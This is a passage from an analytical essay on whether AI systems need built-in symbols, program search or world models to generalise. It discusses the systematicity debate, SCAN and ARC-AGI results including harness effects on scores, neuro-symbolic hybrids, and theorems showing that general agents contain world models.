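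Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, object that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others made of the same parts. No native speaker understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might well know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's. Their argument runs as follows:

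1. Thought is systematic.
2. A symbolic architecture explains this, because it builds complex representations out of reusable parts and processes them by rules that depend on how the parts fit together.
3. A neural network does not explain it, unless the network implements a symbolic architecture.
4. So the mind has a symbolic architecture, and a neural network can at most describe the hardware it runs on.

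This conclusion is about the human mind. It supports a requirement on AI only if whatever explains systematicity in people is also necessary for systematicity in machines.

### Is thought systematic, and do symbols explain it?

Fodor and Pylyshyn chose systematicity because it is hard to deny. An earlier argument for symbols relied on the claim that people can understand infinitely many sentences, and the connectionists Rumelhart and McClelland had answered it with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that people have the general ability but run short of memory, since nobody has trouble with a long sentence about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. The reply is reasonable, but a defender of neural networks can also use it to argue that a machine's failures may come from limited memory rather than missing competence.

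A symbolic architecture makes systematicity easy to get but doesn't guarantee it, and connectionists say the same about suitably designed networks. This weakens the claim that symbols explain systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn suppose that English has the sentence pattern "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase", and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, so "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are both sentences. But a symbolic grammar could instead have one class of phrases for subjects and another for objects, and a speaker of that language might be able to say the first sentence and not the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through such a stage, but this doesn't follow from children's use of symbols.

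### Smolensky's reply and "mere implementation"

The case against networks rests on the difficulty of representing who did what to whom. Suppose a network represents the belief that John loves Mary by switching on three features: John-as-agent, loves and Mary-as-patient. To add the belief that Bill hates Sally, it switches on three more. But the belief that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally would switch on the same six. The network could instead have a separate feature for each complete combination, such as John-as-the-agent-of-loving-Mary, but Fodor and Pylyshyn estimate that it would then need about as many features as there are sentences.

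Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, published a way round this in 1990. His method represents each word and each role by a list of numbers, multiplies every number in the word's list by every number in the role's list, and adds up the resulting grids. Let John be (1, 0), the girl (0, 1), the agent role (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "John loves the girl" is

John × agent + girl × patient = [1 1; 0 0] + [0 0; 1 −1] = [1 1; 1 −1],

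and "the girl loves John" is

girl × agent + John × patient = [0 0; 1 1] + [1 −1; 0 0] = [1 −1; 1 1].

The two sentences use the same four units and ingredients, but their grids differ. To find the agent, the network multiplies the grid by the agent's list and halves the result. The first grid gives (1, 0), which is John, and the second gives (0, 1), which is the girl.

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in the same year that John isn't really a part of this grid. They argued that in a symbolic system the symbol for John is present whenever the whole sentence is, and can affect what the system does, whereas in Smolensky's network something has to calculate it first. They also objected that nothing about neural networks in general makes them use such a scheme. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's network among several proposed answers to the challenge, with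 the criticism that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, thought the challenge was misconceived because Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed that connectionists avoid structured representations, when many were trying to build them.

*Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma that connectionists would have faced even after a clear success. A network that can't explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a symbolic "language of thought" isn't an alternative to the symbolic theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn had always granted that a network can implement such a language, since an engineer can use one to build a general-purpose computer.

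Implementing symbols may count as a defeat for a psychologist choosing between theories, but an engineer has no reason to mind. The dilemma shows that "generalisation requires symbols" can mean either that designers must build symbols into the machine or that any machine that generalises will turn out to contain something like symbols. A plain network that developed symbols during training would refute the first claim and support the second.

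In response to the dilemma, *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) argues that "not all implementation is 'mere'." If a language model contains grammatical structure, researchers can study which operations it uses, and whether a network needs innate biases to acquire them or can learn them from data. The paper cites work that reconstructed the grammatical trees of sentences from language models' internal states, and further work suggesting that this structure helps cause the models' grammatical behaviour.

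McGrath and Russin also accuse Fodor and Pylyshyn of using "implementation" in two senses. In the strict sense, an implementation carries out a computation that somebody has fully specified beforehand, so it teaches us nothing about that computation, just as a new set of pieces teaches us nothing about chess. In the loose sense, a network implements symbols if it does something recognisably similar. Fodor and Pylyshyn need the loose sense to count a network as an implementation, and the strict one to dismiss it as uninformative. The loose sense also rules out any counterexample to the claim that every systematic machine contains symbols, much as the phrase "upon analysis" did for Newell and Simon's hypothesis.

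### Inferring an architecture from behaviour

Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, thinks this style of argument fails because a different non-symbolic design might explain an ability that one network can't. The argument's defenders infer that a symbolic architecture is probably the right explanation because it can explain the ability and the network can't. Piccinini puts arguments based on Minsky and Papert's exclusive-or proof in the same category.

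Piccinini argues that many internal structures can produce the same behaviour. A brain has finite memory, so it is computationally equivalent to a machine with a very large but finite number of states. People can build such machines with stored programs, with fixed digital circuits, with digital circuits that rewire themselves or without digital parts at all, and there are presumably other ways nobody has thought of. He concludes that the only way to discover the brain's architecture is to examine brains. On his reading of the neuroscience, some human thought does use language-like representations, but the brain doesn't process them digitally, contrary to the classical theory.

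This is a good objection to Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose conclusion is about the brain. Examining brains can't settle what AI requires, though. If neuroscientists found a symbol processor in the brain, that would show how people manage to be systematic, but a machine might still be able to do it differently.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against two mistakes in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024). One is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the competence, when something incidental may have caused the failure. The other is to deny that a successful model has the competence because its mechanism isn't the human one, which makes the human mechanism part of the definition of the ability.

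The mechanism can still be evidence of whether a model will generalise. If researchers found that a model answers by looking up stored phrases, they would have good reason to expect it to fail on new ones. But the objection would then be to the expected failures, and researchers couldn't predict failures just from the fact that a model works differently from people.

### SCAN and the word "jump"

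Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument experimentally in 2018. Their data set, SCAN, contains about 20,000 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions that carry it out. For example, "jump twice after walk left" becomes LTURN WALK JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on the others, and the results depended heavily on which commands were in each group.

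| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| All those without "turn left", plus "turn left" alone | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All those without "jump", plus "jump" alone | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last case, the networks had learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump", but couldn't carry out "jump twice". They closely resembled the phrase-book learner that Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined. "Turn left" was easier, probably because turning left is part of the answer to many other commands, such as "walk left". The random test, the usual way to test a network, did not reveal the problem.

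Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that an ordinary transformer could pass tests of generalising to new combinations if they changed its training. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains the network on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own made-up language. In one puzzle, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "do that three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. The words mean something else in the next puzzle, so memorising their meanings doesn't help. The network has to use the worked examples in each puzzle to interpret new combinations.

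Lake and Baroni gave similar puzzles to 25 people, who answered about 81% correctly. The transformer scored about 82% and made some of the same kinds of mistake as the people, because they had deliberately included such mistakes in its training. When Lake and Baroni adapted the method to SCAN, the transformer made errors on fewer than 1% of the combinations with "jump", but it got everything wrong on the test with longer commands.

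These results count against the claim that a network needs symbols built into its architecture to combine familiar words in new ways. The architecture was a standard transformer, which did much worse with standard training. The series of puzzles made the difference, because the only reliable way to solve them was to work out the words' meanings and combine them. In Mackie's terms for causes, the transformer and the puzzles are each a non-redundant part of a sufficient set of conditions.

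A defender of symbols could answer that Lake and Baroni have only moved the requirement from the architecture to the training data, since training on their puzzles does what a symbolic architecture would otherwise do. That's partly right, but the defender concedes a lot by saying it, because an engineer can meet a requirement on the data without building in any symbols.

The data also may not need to take the form of puzzles. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022), Patel and colleagues got nearly perfect results on the "jump" test with ordinary training by making simple changes to the training commands, such as adding many more action words. SCAN has very few action words, so a network trained on it has little evidence that "jump" should behave like "walk". In *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025), Redhardt and colleagues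 found that standard networks learned to handle new combinations of familiar subtasks when the networks and the training data were made larger, as long as the training tasks covered enough of the possible combinations. Where this worked, a simple linear calculation could recover the separate parts of a task from the network's internal activity. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Uselis and colleagues studied images and found that the variety of combinations mattered more than the amount of data.

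So the best-supported requirement is that the training data must include each part in enough different combinations for a network to learn that the parts are interchangeable. Architecture can reduce the number of combinations needed. These experiments don't show that a plain network can learn from as few combinations as a child does, and most of them use small artificial worlds in which the experimenter knows what all the parts are.

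Longer commands are a separate difficulty. Zhou and colleagues (2022) largely overcame it by prompting a pretrained language model to break each command into shorter ones and solve them in order. With 14 worked examples in its prompts, the model got at least 99% of the longer commands right, compared with 16% when it only reasoned step by step. People wrote the examples that showed the model how to break up commands, so the success should be credited to the model and its prompt together.

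Fodor and McLaughlin would not accept any of these networks as an answer, because they wanted an architecture that guarantees systematicity, and a transformer is systematic only if its training goes well. One can define systematicity that strictly, but a looser definition is enough for judging whether a machine will understand the next sentence it is given.

### ARC-AGI and program search

The computer scientist François Chollet made a related claim about reasoning. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a memorised solution shouldn't help.

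Language models did badly at this for years, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In an interview that June, Chollet said that language models store many small programs, or patterns of solution, and retrieve whichever fits. He said they couldn't put together a new program for a problem unlike any they had seen. He recommended combining neural networks, which are good at guessing where to look, with an explicit search through possible programs.

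Six months later, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet accepted this as a breakthrough and suggested that o3 was in effect searching for a program written in ordinary language as a chain of reasoning. OpenAI's researchers described o3 as a language model with further training.

Both descriptions could be true, but whether o3 meets the requirement depends on what counts as program search. If it means a separate component that generates and tests programs, then on OpenAI's description o3 is a counterexample. If it includes any process that tries out ideas in words and keeps the ones that work, o3 meets the requirement, and so would most careful thinking. Chollet was right that the models of early 2024 lacked something. They retrieved an answer in one go, and doing more work on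 each problem helped. He had less support for proposing a particular kind of machinery to do that work.

The next test, ARC-AGI-2, used harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a competition to solve it and the best scored 24%. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, gives the winner's cost as $0.20 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues say the year's defining theme was the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one puzzle.

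Whether generalisation requires program search depends partly on what counts as a program. The Tiny Recursive Model, a 2025 neural network with seven million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 without pretraining on text or writing a program in any programming language. If its parameters count as a program, then all neural network training is program search, and the claim that generalisation requires program search doesn't rule out anything engineers want to build.

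General-purpose models then overtook the competition entries. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026.

It scored only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. Players must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated the games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took this further. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a compact shorthand that Astra devised to record positions, rules and plans, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

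These notes are symbols on any reasonable definition. Nobody gave the model a notation for the games, but models of this kind learn from text that people wrote, including mathematics and computer code, so human symbols came in through the training data. The notes are also poor evidence of what happens inside the model, just as a shopping list is poor evidence of how the brain stores words. Still, they weaken the claim that a system can work with symbols only if its designers build them in.

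### Which system scored 99.9%?

Astra has two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and controls what the model can see of its own past.

Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories so that they fit in the model's input.

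OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the model also lost its oldest moves. Preserving the reasoning and summarising the record nearly tripled its score.

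| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with both settings on | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no extended reasoning | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 96.7% |

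(The scores compare the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so they are not the share of games it finished. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.)

OpenAI sells the service that includes these settings, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But ARC Prize ran the Astra tests, and the effect is very large. Astra did better with the adapter and no extended reasoning than with maximum reasoning and no adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games. Sol had used the Standard harness, so the comparison mixes an improvement in the model with a change in the test.

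GPT-5.6 Sol failed partly because the harness kept erasing what the model had worked out. Anyone who saw it fail might have concluded that language models can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, which is the first mistake that Millière and Rathkopf warn about.

A harness can also make a model look more capable than it is. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, its organisers kept custom harnesses off the official leaderboard because they wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the harness's writers. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-written harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's writers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The writers had worked out how to play the first game, and their solution didn't transfer. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for particular games. It gives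 the model a better memory, but the model still has to discover the rules.

The system that has the property is therefore different in each case. Astra with its own notes can learn most of these games efficiently. Astra with preserved reasoning can learn nearly all of them more efficiently than a typical person, and it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. Preserved reasoning evidently helps a great deal, but Astra scored 62.7% without it, so learning such games in general doesn't require it.

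Neither harness includes a program-search component or built-in symbols, or gives the model a way to run code. Both scores therefore count against the claim that a system needs an explicit program searcher to handle new problems of this kind. The main weakness of this evidence is that OpenAI doesn't disclose Astra's full design, and even ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so outsiders can't rule out that Astra does something similar to what Chollet recommended.

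The games are also limited, as ARC Prize notes, to deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. In *AI #197*, Zvi calls Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model, and finds it more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

### What remains of the case for hybrids

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s for combining neural networks with symbols. In his best-known example, a simple network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. When given 0111, a person would answer 0111, but the network tends to answer 0110.

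The reason lies in how such a network learns. After each example, training changes the weight on a connection from an input by an amount proportional to

error × input.

The last digit was 0 in every training example, so the weights from that input never change. The network learns nothing about what to do when that digit is 1, however long it trains, and what it has learned about copying the other digits doesn't carry over. A program with the rule "output = input" avoids this problem because its variable can stand for any number.

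Marcus was right about these networks. Later designs, including transformers, avoid the problem in part by using the same weights at every position, so what a network learns about copying one digit applies to the rest. Marcus can reasonably say that shared weights build in a little of what a variable does. But they build in much less than explicit rules and variables would, and if they count as symbolic, most of the networks he criticises are already hybrids.

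In 2025 Marcus argued that systems such as o3 had vindicated him, because they did better when they could write and run code, and a network that runs code combines a network with a symbolic system. This is correct on his definition, and such combinations are clearly useful. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is explicit search with explicit symbols, but the model built the search itself and had already done well on these games when it could not run code.

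Hybrids may also be much cheaper. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a purely symbolic system, AlexNot, that searches for short programs to explain each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. They report that it scored 13.3% on the public puzzles at $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times less than the best entries of 2025 cost. Running it with the purely neural winning entry raised the score on the competition's leaderboard to 31.5%.

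They take this to show that neural and symbolic methods work better together than either does alone. The self-reported results are some evidence for that, although combining any two systems that make different mistakes tends to help. The researchers don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Claude Opus 5's 90.4% on the same kind of puzzle shows that a general-purpose model can do far better than their combination, though at a much higher price.

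An engineer with a small budget or a need to read and check the reasoning may therefore have good reason to build symbols in. Marcus makes the stronger claim that pure language models won't reach general intelligence without symbols. No existing system settles this, because nobody has built an undisputed example of general intelligence by any method. But the failures that people used to cite for the claim, on new combinations of words and unfamiliar puzzles, were those of particular networks with particular training. Later networks have overcome many of them without a symbolic component.

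## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world, and must it be built in?

LeCun argues that a machine needs a world model to act safely. This can mean that a capable agent must contain such a model, however the agent acquired it, or that engineers must design the agent around one. An agent that learned a world model through ordinary training would be consistent with the first claim but refute the second.

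"World model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) covers systems that predict raw observations, such as the next frames of a video; systems that predict a compressed internal state; and language models as "implicit" world models. In reinforcement learning, as in LeCun's argument, the term usually means something that predicts the results of actions, so a record of the current state alone, such as the position of every piece on a board, doesn't count.

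### LeCun's predictor and Brooks's robots

LeCun set out his design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. One module estimates the current state of the world. Another proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the result, and a cost module scores it. The machine adjusts the proposed actions until the predicted cost is low, and only then acts. A language model produces one token after another, with no separate step for checking their consequences. LeCun argues that his design would be safer because engineers could write limits into the cost module, and the machine would reject any plan it predicted would break them.

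LeCun also thinks the predictor shouldn't predict pixels. Nobody can predict how every leaf in a video will move, and a system that tries to will waste most of its capacity. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns a compressed description of a scene and predicts only the description. In 2025 researchers at Meta, where he then worked, trained a model of this kind called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video, followed by about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple movements, such as picking up an object and putting it down, for robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data. This shows that the design is sufficient for some simple manipulation, but not whether other designs would do as well.

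In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot can act intelligently without a central model of its world. He built robots out of layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors. One layer steered away from obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robots had no central map, but they got around busy offices because they could look again whenever something moved. Brooks concluded that the world is its own best model, since a stored model goes out of date.

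Looking again helps a robot only with things it can see now. If a robot has to decide whether its battery will last for a trip to the far end of the building, it can't observe the outcome before it sets off. Still, engineers have since trained many "model-free" agents, which have no component designed to predict the results of their actions, and some handle a wide range of tasks. Either these agents manage without a world model, as Brooks would expect, or they have acquired one that nobody designed.

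### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue for the second answer with a proof. Like the proofs that some architectures cannot do some tasks, it depends on its assumptions. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and always sees which state it is in.

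The agent receives goals built from sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen eventually" or "be in the hall at the next step". A goal can require several sub-goals in order, and it can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

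The agent can be imperfect, with a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The proof assumes this level of competence but nothing about how the agent reasons.

Richens and colleagues prove that someone who knows only what such an agent would choose, given each goal, can estimate every P in the environment with an error of at most

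√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent that usually fails must carry accurate information if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.99, the goals must be about a hundred times as deep to give the same guarantee as for a perfect agent.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001 and a perfect agent handles goals of depth 201, the error in the estimated probability can be as large as 0.003. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem and still treat an unlikely accident as impossible.

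### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot succeeds in 30% of its attempts to climb a certain ramp, and an observer wants to discover this figure from the robot's choices alone. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then succeed in at most k of 100 attempts, or press a blue button and then succeed in more than k of 100 attempts. The robot can't change its success rate, so it only has to choose the right button. The observer asks which button it would press for each value of k.

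| k | Chance of at most k successes (red) | Chance of more than k successes (blue) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 37.7% | 62.3% | Blue |
| 29 | 46.2% | 53.8% | Blue |
| 30 | 54.9% | 45.1% | Red |
| 31 | 63.3% | 36.7% | Red |

A perfect robot switches from blue to red at k = 30, so the observer estimates the probability as 30/100, or 0.3.

A robot with δ = 0.2 may press red at k = 29, because 46.2% is more than four fifths of 53.8%, and may press blue at k = 30 for a similar reason. But it must press blue at 28 and red at 31, so its first red comes at 29, 30 or 31, and the estimate is off by at most 0.01. With δ = 0.9, the first red can come anywhere from 24 to 36, which still gives a fairly good estimate of the probability.

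These 100 tries make a goal of depth 201, with one sub-goal for the button and two for each try (reaching the ramp and trying it, then the result). With n = 201, the theorem's bound is 0.046 for a perfect robot, 0.051 for δ = 0.2 and 0.145 for δ = 0.9. The errors in this example are much smaller than these bounds.

Failing a certain number of times is an unusual goal for a robot, and the formal version lists all of the more than 10<sup>25</sup> orders in which at most 30 successes could occur. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough. The observer can ask the robot to choose between succeeding on one try and failing on several tries in a row. A perfect robot chooses one success (30%) over four failures in a row (24%), but three failures in a row (34.3%) over one success.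 So (1 − P)<sup>4</sup> < P < (1 − P)<sup>3</sup>, which places P between 0.276 and 0.318 after two questions. Longer runs narrow the range further. These simpler goals make the theorem more convincing, because an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals for it to apply.

### What the experiments tested

Richens and colleagues tried a procedure of this simpler kind in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then tried to recover the world's probabilities from the agents' choices. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 using goals of depth 10, 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error was still 0.155 at depth 600, presumably because they had learned too little for deeper goals to reveal anything more.

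Every agent failed completely at some goals. This makes δ equal to 1, where the theorem guarantees nothing. The researchers could still recover the probabilities fairly accurately as long as the agents did well on average.

However, each of these agents built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, although the recovery procedure had no access to that model. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a world model from the choices of an agent known to have one. A test on agents trained without any predictor would have been much more informative about the dispute between LeCun and Brooks.

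### Agents that need no such model

A second theorem in the same paper concerns agents whose goals are only about the next state. Suppose such an agent has to turn on a light with one press of a red or blue button, and it presses red. No choice is better if red works 90% of the time and blue 10%, but the same is true if both buttons work half the time or neither ever works. The agent's choices therefore put no limits on either button's probability of working, even if it always chooses perfectly. Richens and colleagues conclude that world models become necessary only for agents that pursue goals over several steps.

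The variety of goals also matters. An agent that has one fixed goal and reacts only to the current state is equivalent to a list of one action per state. With 20 states and 5 actions, the list can hold at most 20 × log<sub>2</sub>(5) ≈ 46 bits, far too little to specify the probability of every outcome for all 100 state-action pairs. So a machine that does one job can do it perfectly without containing a full model of its world. The theorem gives no reason to think that Brooks's robots, which had a few fixed behaviours, contained such a model.

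Adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Suppose the temperature of a room and the reading on its thermometer always change together. An agent can plan by predicting which pair of values will follow each action, without knowing which value causes the other. But if someone replaces the thermometer with a faulty one that reads far too low, an agent that thinks the reading causes the temperature may expect the room to freeze.

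### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes an agent that never chooses at random and an environment it can see completely. Cifuentes removes both assumptions, but the guarantee becomes weaker. An agent that tosses a coin between red and blue always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so if δ is 0.5 or more, an observer may learn nothing from the agent's choices. If δ is lower, the agent must favour the better button whenever the difference between the two is large enough, and the observer can look for the point where its preference changes. For 100 tries at the ramp with δ = 0.2, the bound on the error rises from 0.051 to 0.081.

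The result for hidden states is odd because it holds even in a world where every place looks the same. The agent can still reach the ramp by wandering at random for long enough, so it only has to decide which button to press first. To choose well for every k, its choices must reflect the ramp's true probability, and the observer can recover that probability as before. As Cifuentes notes, this agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. It's also hard to see how the agent could have learned the probability from experience.

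The oddity arises because the goals are about the true states, which the agent can't see. The conclusion fails if the goals are instead about what the agent observes. In a world where everything looks the same, every policy then does equally well, so the best policy reveals nothing. Cifuentes adds that the result may also fail if the agent has to hurry, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

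Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead prove that an agent must encode a model that predicts its observations if it is optimal for a rich enough class of goals. Their result applies to POMDPs, which are environments that the agent can see only in part. A real agent could more plausibly have learned such a model than the probabilities of states it never sees. The proof assumes that the environment can restart, so that an observer can recreate the same history and question the agent repeatedly. Restarts that only roughly recreate the history add a small error and greatly reduce the number of trials. Restarts are easy to arrange in a simulator but much harder for a robot in a home.

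### What follows for design

Richens and colleagues prove their theorem for any architecture and any training method. A transformer, a recurrent network or a machine built to LeCun's plan would have to contain a world model if it were competent enough. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a general agent contains a model, but not that engineers must design one in. The conference version is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). The latest version replaces "need" with "contain", which describes the proof better.

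They conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a key reason to use model-free methods and gives a reason to use architectures with explicit models. The theorem does rule out a general agent that is "model-free" in the sense of having no information about how its world works. But the word normally describes a method of training, and the theorem doesn't rule out that model-free training produces a general agent. It implies only that such training would also produce a world model. An engineer could equally take this as a reason not to build one in.

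There may still be practical reasons to build in an explicit world model. Richens and colleagues mention that explicit models can help agents learn from less experience and can make them easier to interpret. The theorem doesn't establish these advantages, so they need separate evidence.

Two agents that play the computer game Minecraft offer a rough comparison. DreamerV3, published in 2023, has a component that learns to predict the game, and it practises inside those predictions. It learned to collect diamonds, a task with many steps, without any human examples. OpenAI's 2022 agent had no such component and could make diamond tools. It learned by imitating people in about 70,000 hours of video, then improved through reinforcement learning. So an agent doesn't need a built-in predictor to get diamonds, but the one without it had a great deal of human help.

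LeCun could fairly answer that Minecraft is only a game, and that his claim is about the physical world, which is full of detail nobody can put into words. That claim is still unsettled. The best evidence for it would be that agents without a built-in predictor keep failing at physical tasks as their data and computation grow, while agents with one succeed.

### Does the agent use the model?

An observer who can work out a probability from an agent's choices hasn't shown that the agent represents that probability anywhere. Suppose an engineer writes down the right button for every question of the kind used in the proof. The world with 20 states and 5 actions has at most 2,000 probabilities. With 100 values of k for each, the list has 200,000 one-bit entries, or 25 kilobytes. A second list of 400 entries could give the action to take in each state to reach any other. An agent made of these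 two lists would choose perfectly on all these goals, and an observer could recover the whole world model from it. But a probability of 0.3 would appear in the lists only as the point where a row of entries changes from blue to red, and the agent couldn't use the lists to predict anything.

A defender of the theorem can reply that the agent would fail at other goals. As Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no list could cover them all. An agent of reasonable size that handled every goal would have to calculate its answers, and an internal predictor is an obvious way to do that. This argument about limited resources is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof, which uses only the small set of goals that fits in the list.

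Richens and colleagues say the theorem establishes that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not whether the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows.

To find that out, researchers have to look inside the agent. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. Simple calculations on the agent's internal activity predicted where it would later push the boxes. When the researchers changed that activity, the agent followed the altered plan. This is much better evidence than a recoverable model because it shows that an internal prediction affects what the agent does. Nobody had designed the agent to plan, so the result also counts against the claim that engineers must build planning in.

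### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked on control theory, made a more famous claim in an older theorem, which they published in 1970 as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does. People still cite the title as proof that effective control requires a model.

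According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby proved only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby called this fixed set of responses a model, but the response can be the same in every state. For example, keeping the shutters closed makes a room reliably dark in any weather, so on Conant and Ashby's account it counts as a model of the weather.

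In 2021 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made a similar criticism and proposed a fix. In his version, the regulator collects data about the system and must decide what to store before it learns which of many goals it will face. If every difference in the system's probabilities could matter for some goal, the regulator has to store all of those probabilities. As in Richens and colleagues' theorem, the regulator needs a model because it may face many different goals. If it had only one narrow goal, it could discard any information irrelevant to that goal.

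### Do different routes end in similar internals?

The two lists and a planner could make the same choices in completely different ways. But if successful systems usually had similar internals, how they acquired them would matter less, and the shared internals would be a better candidate for a requirement.

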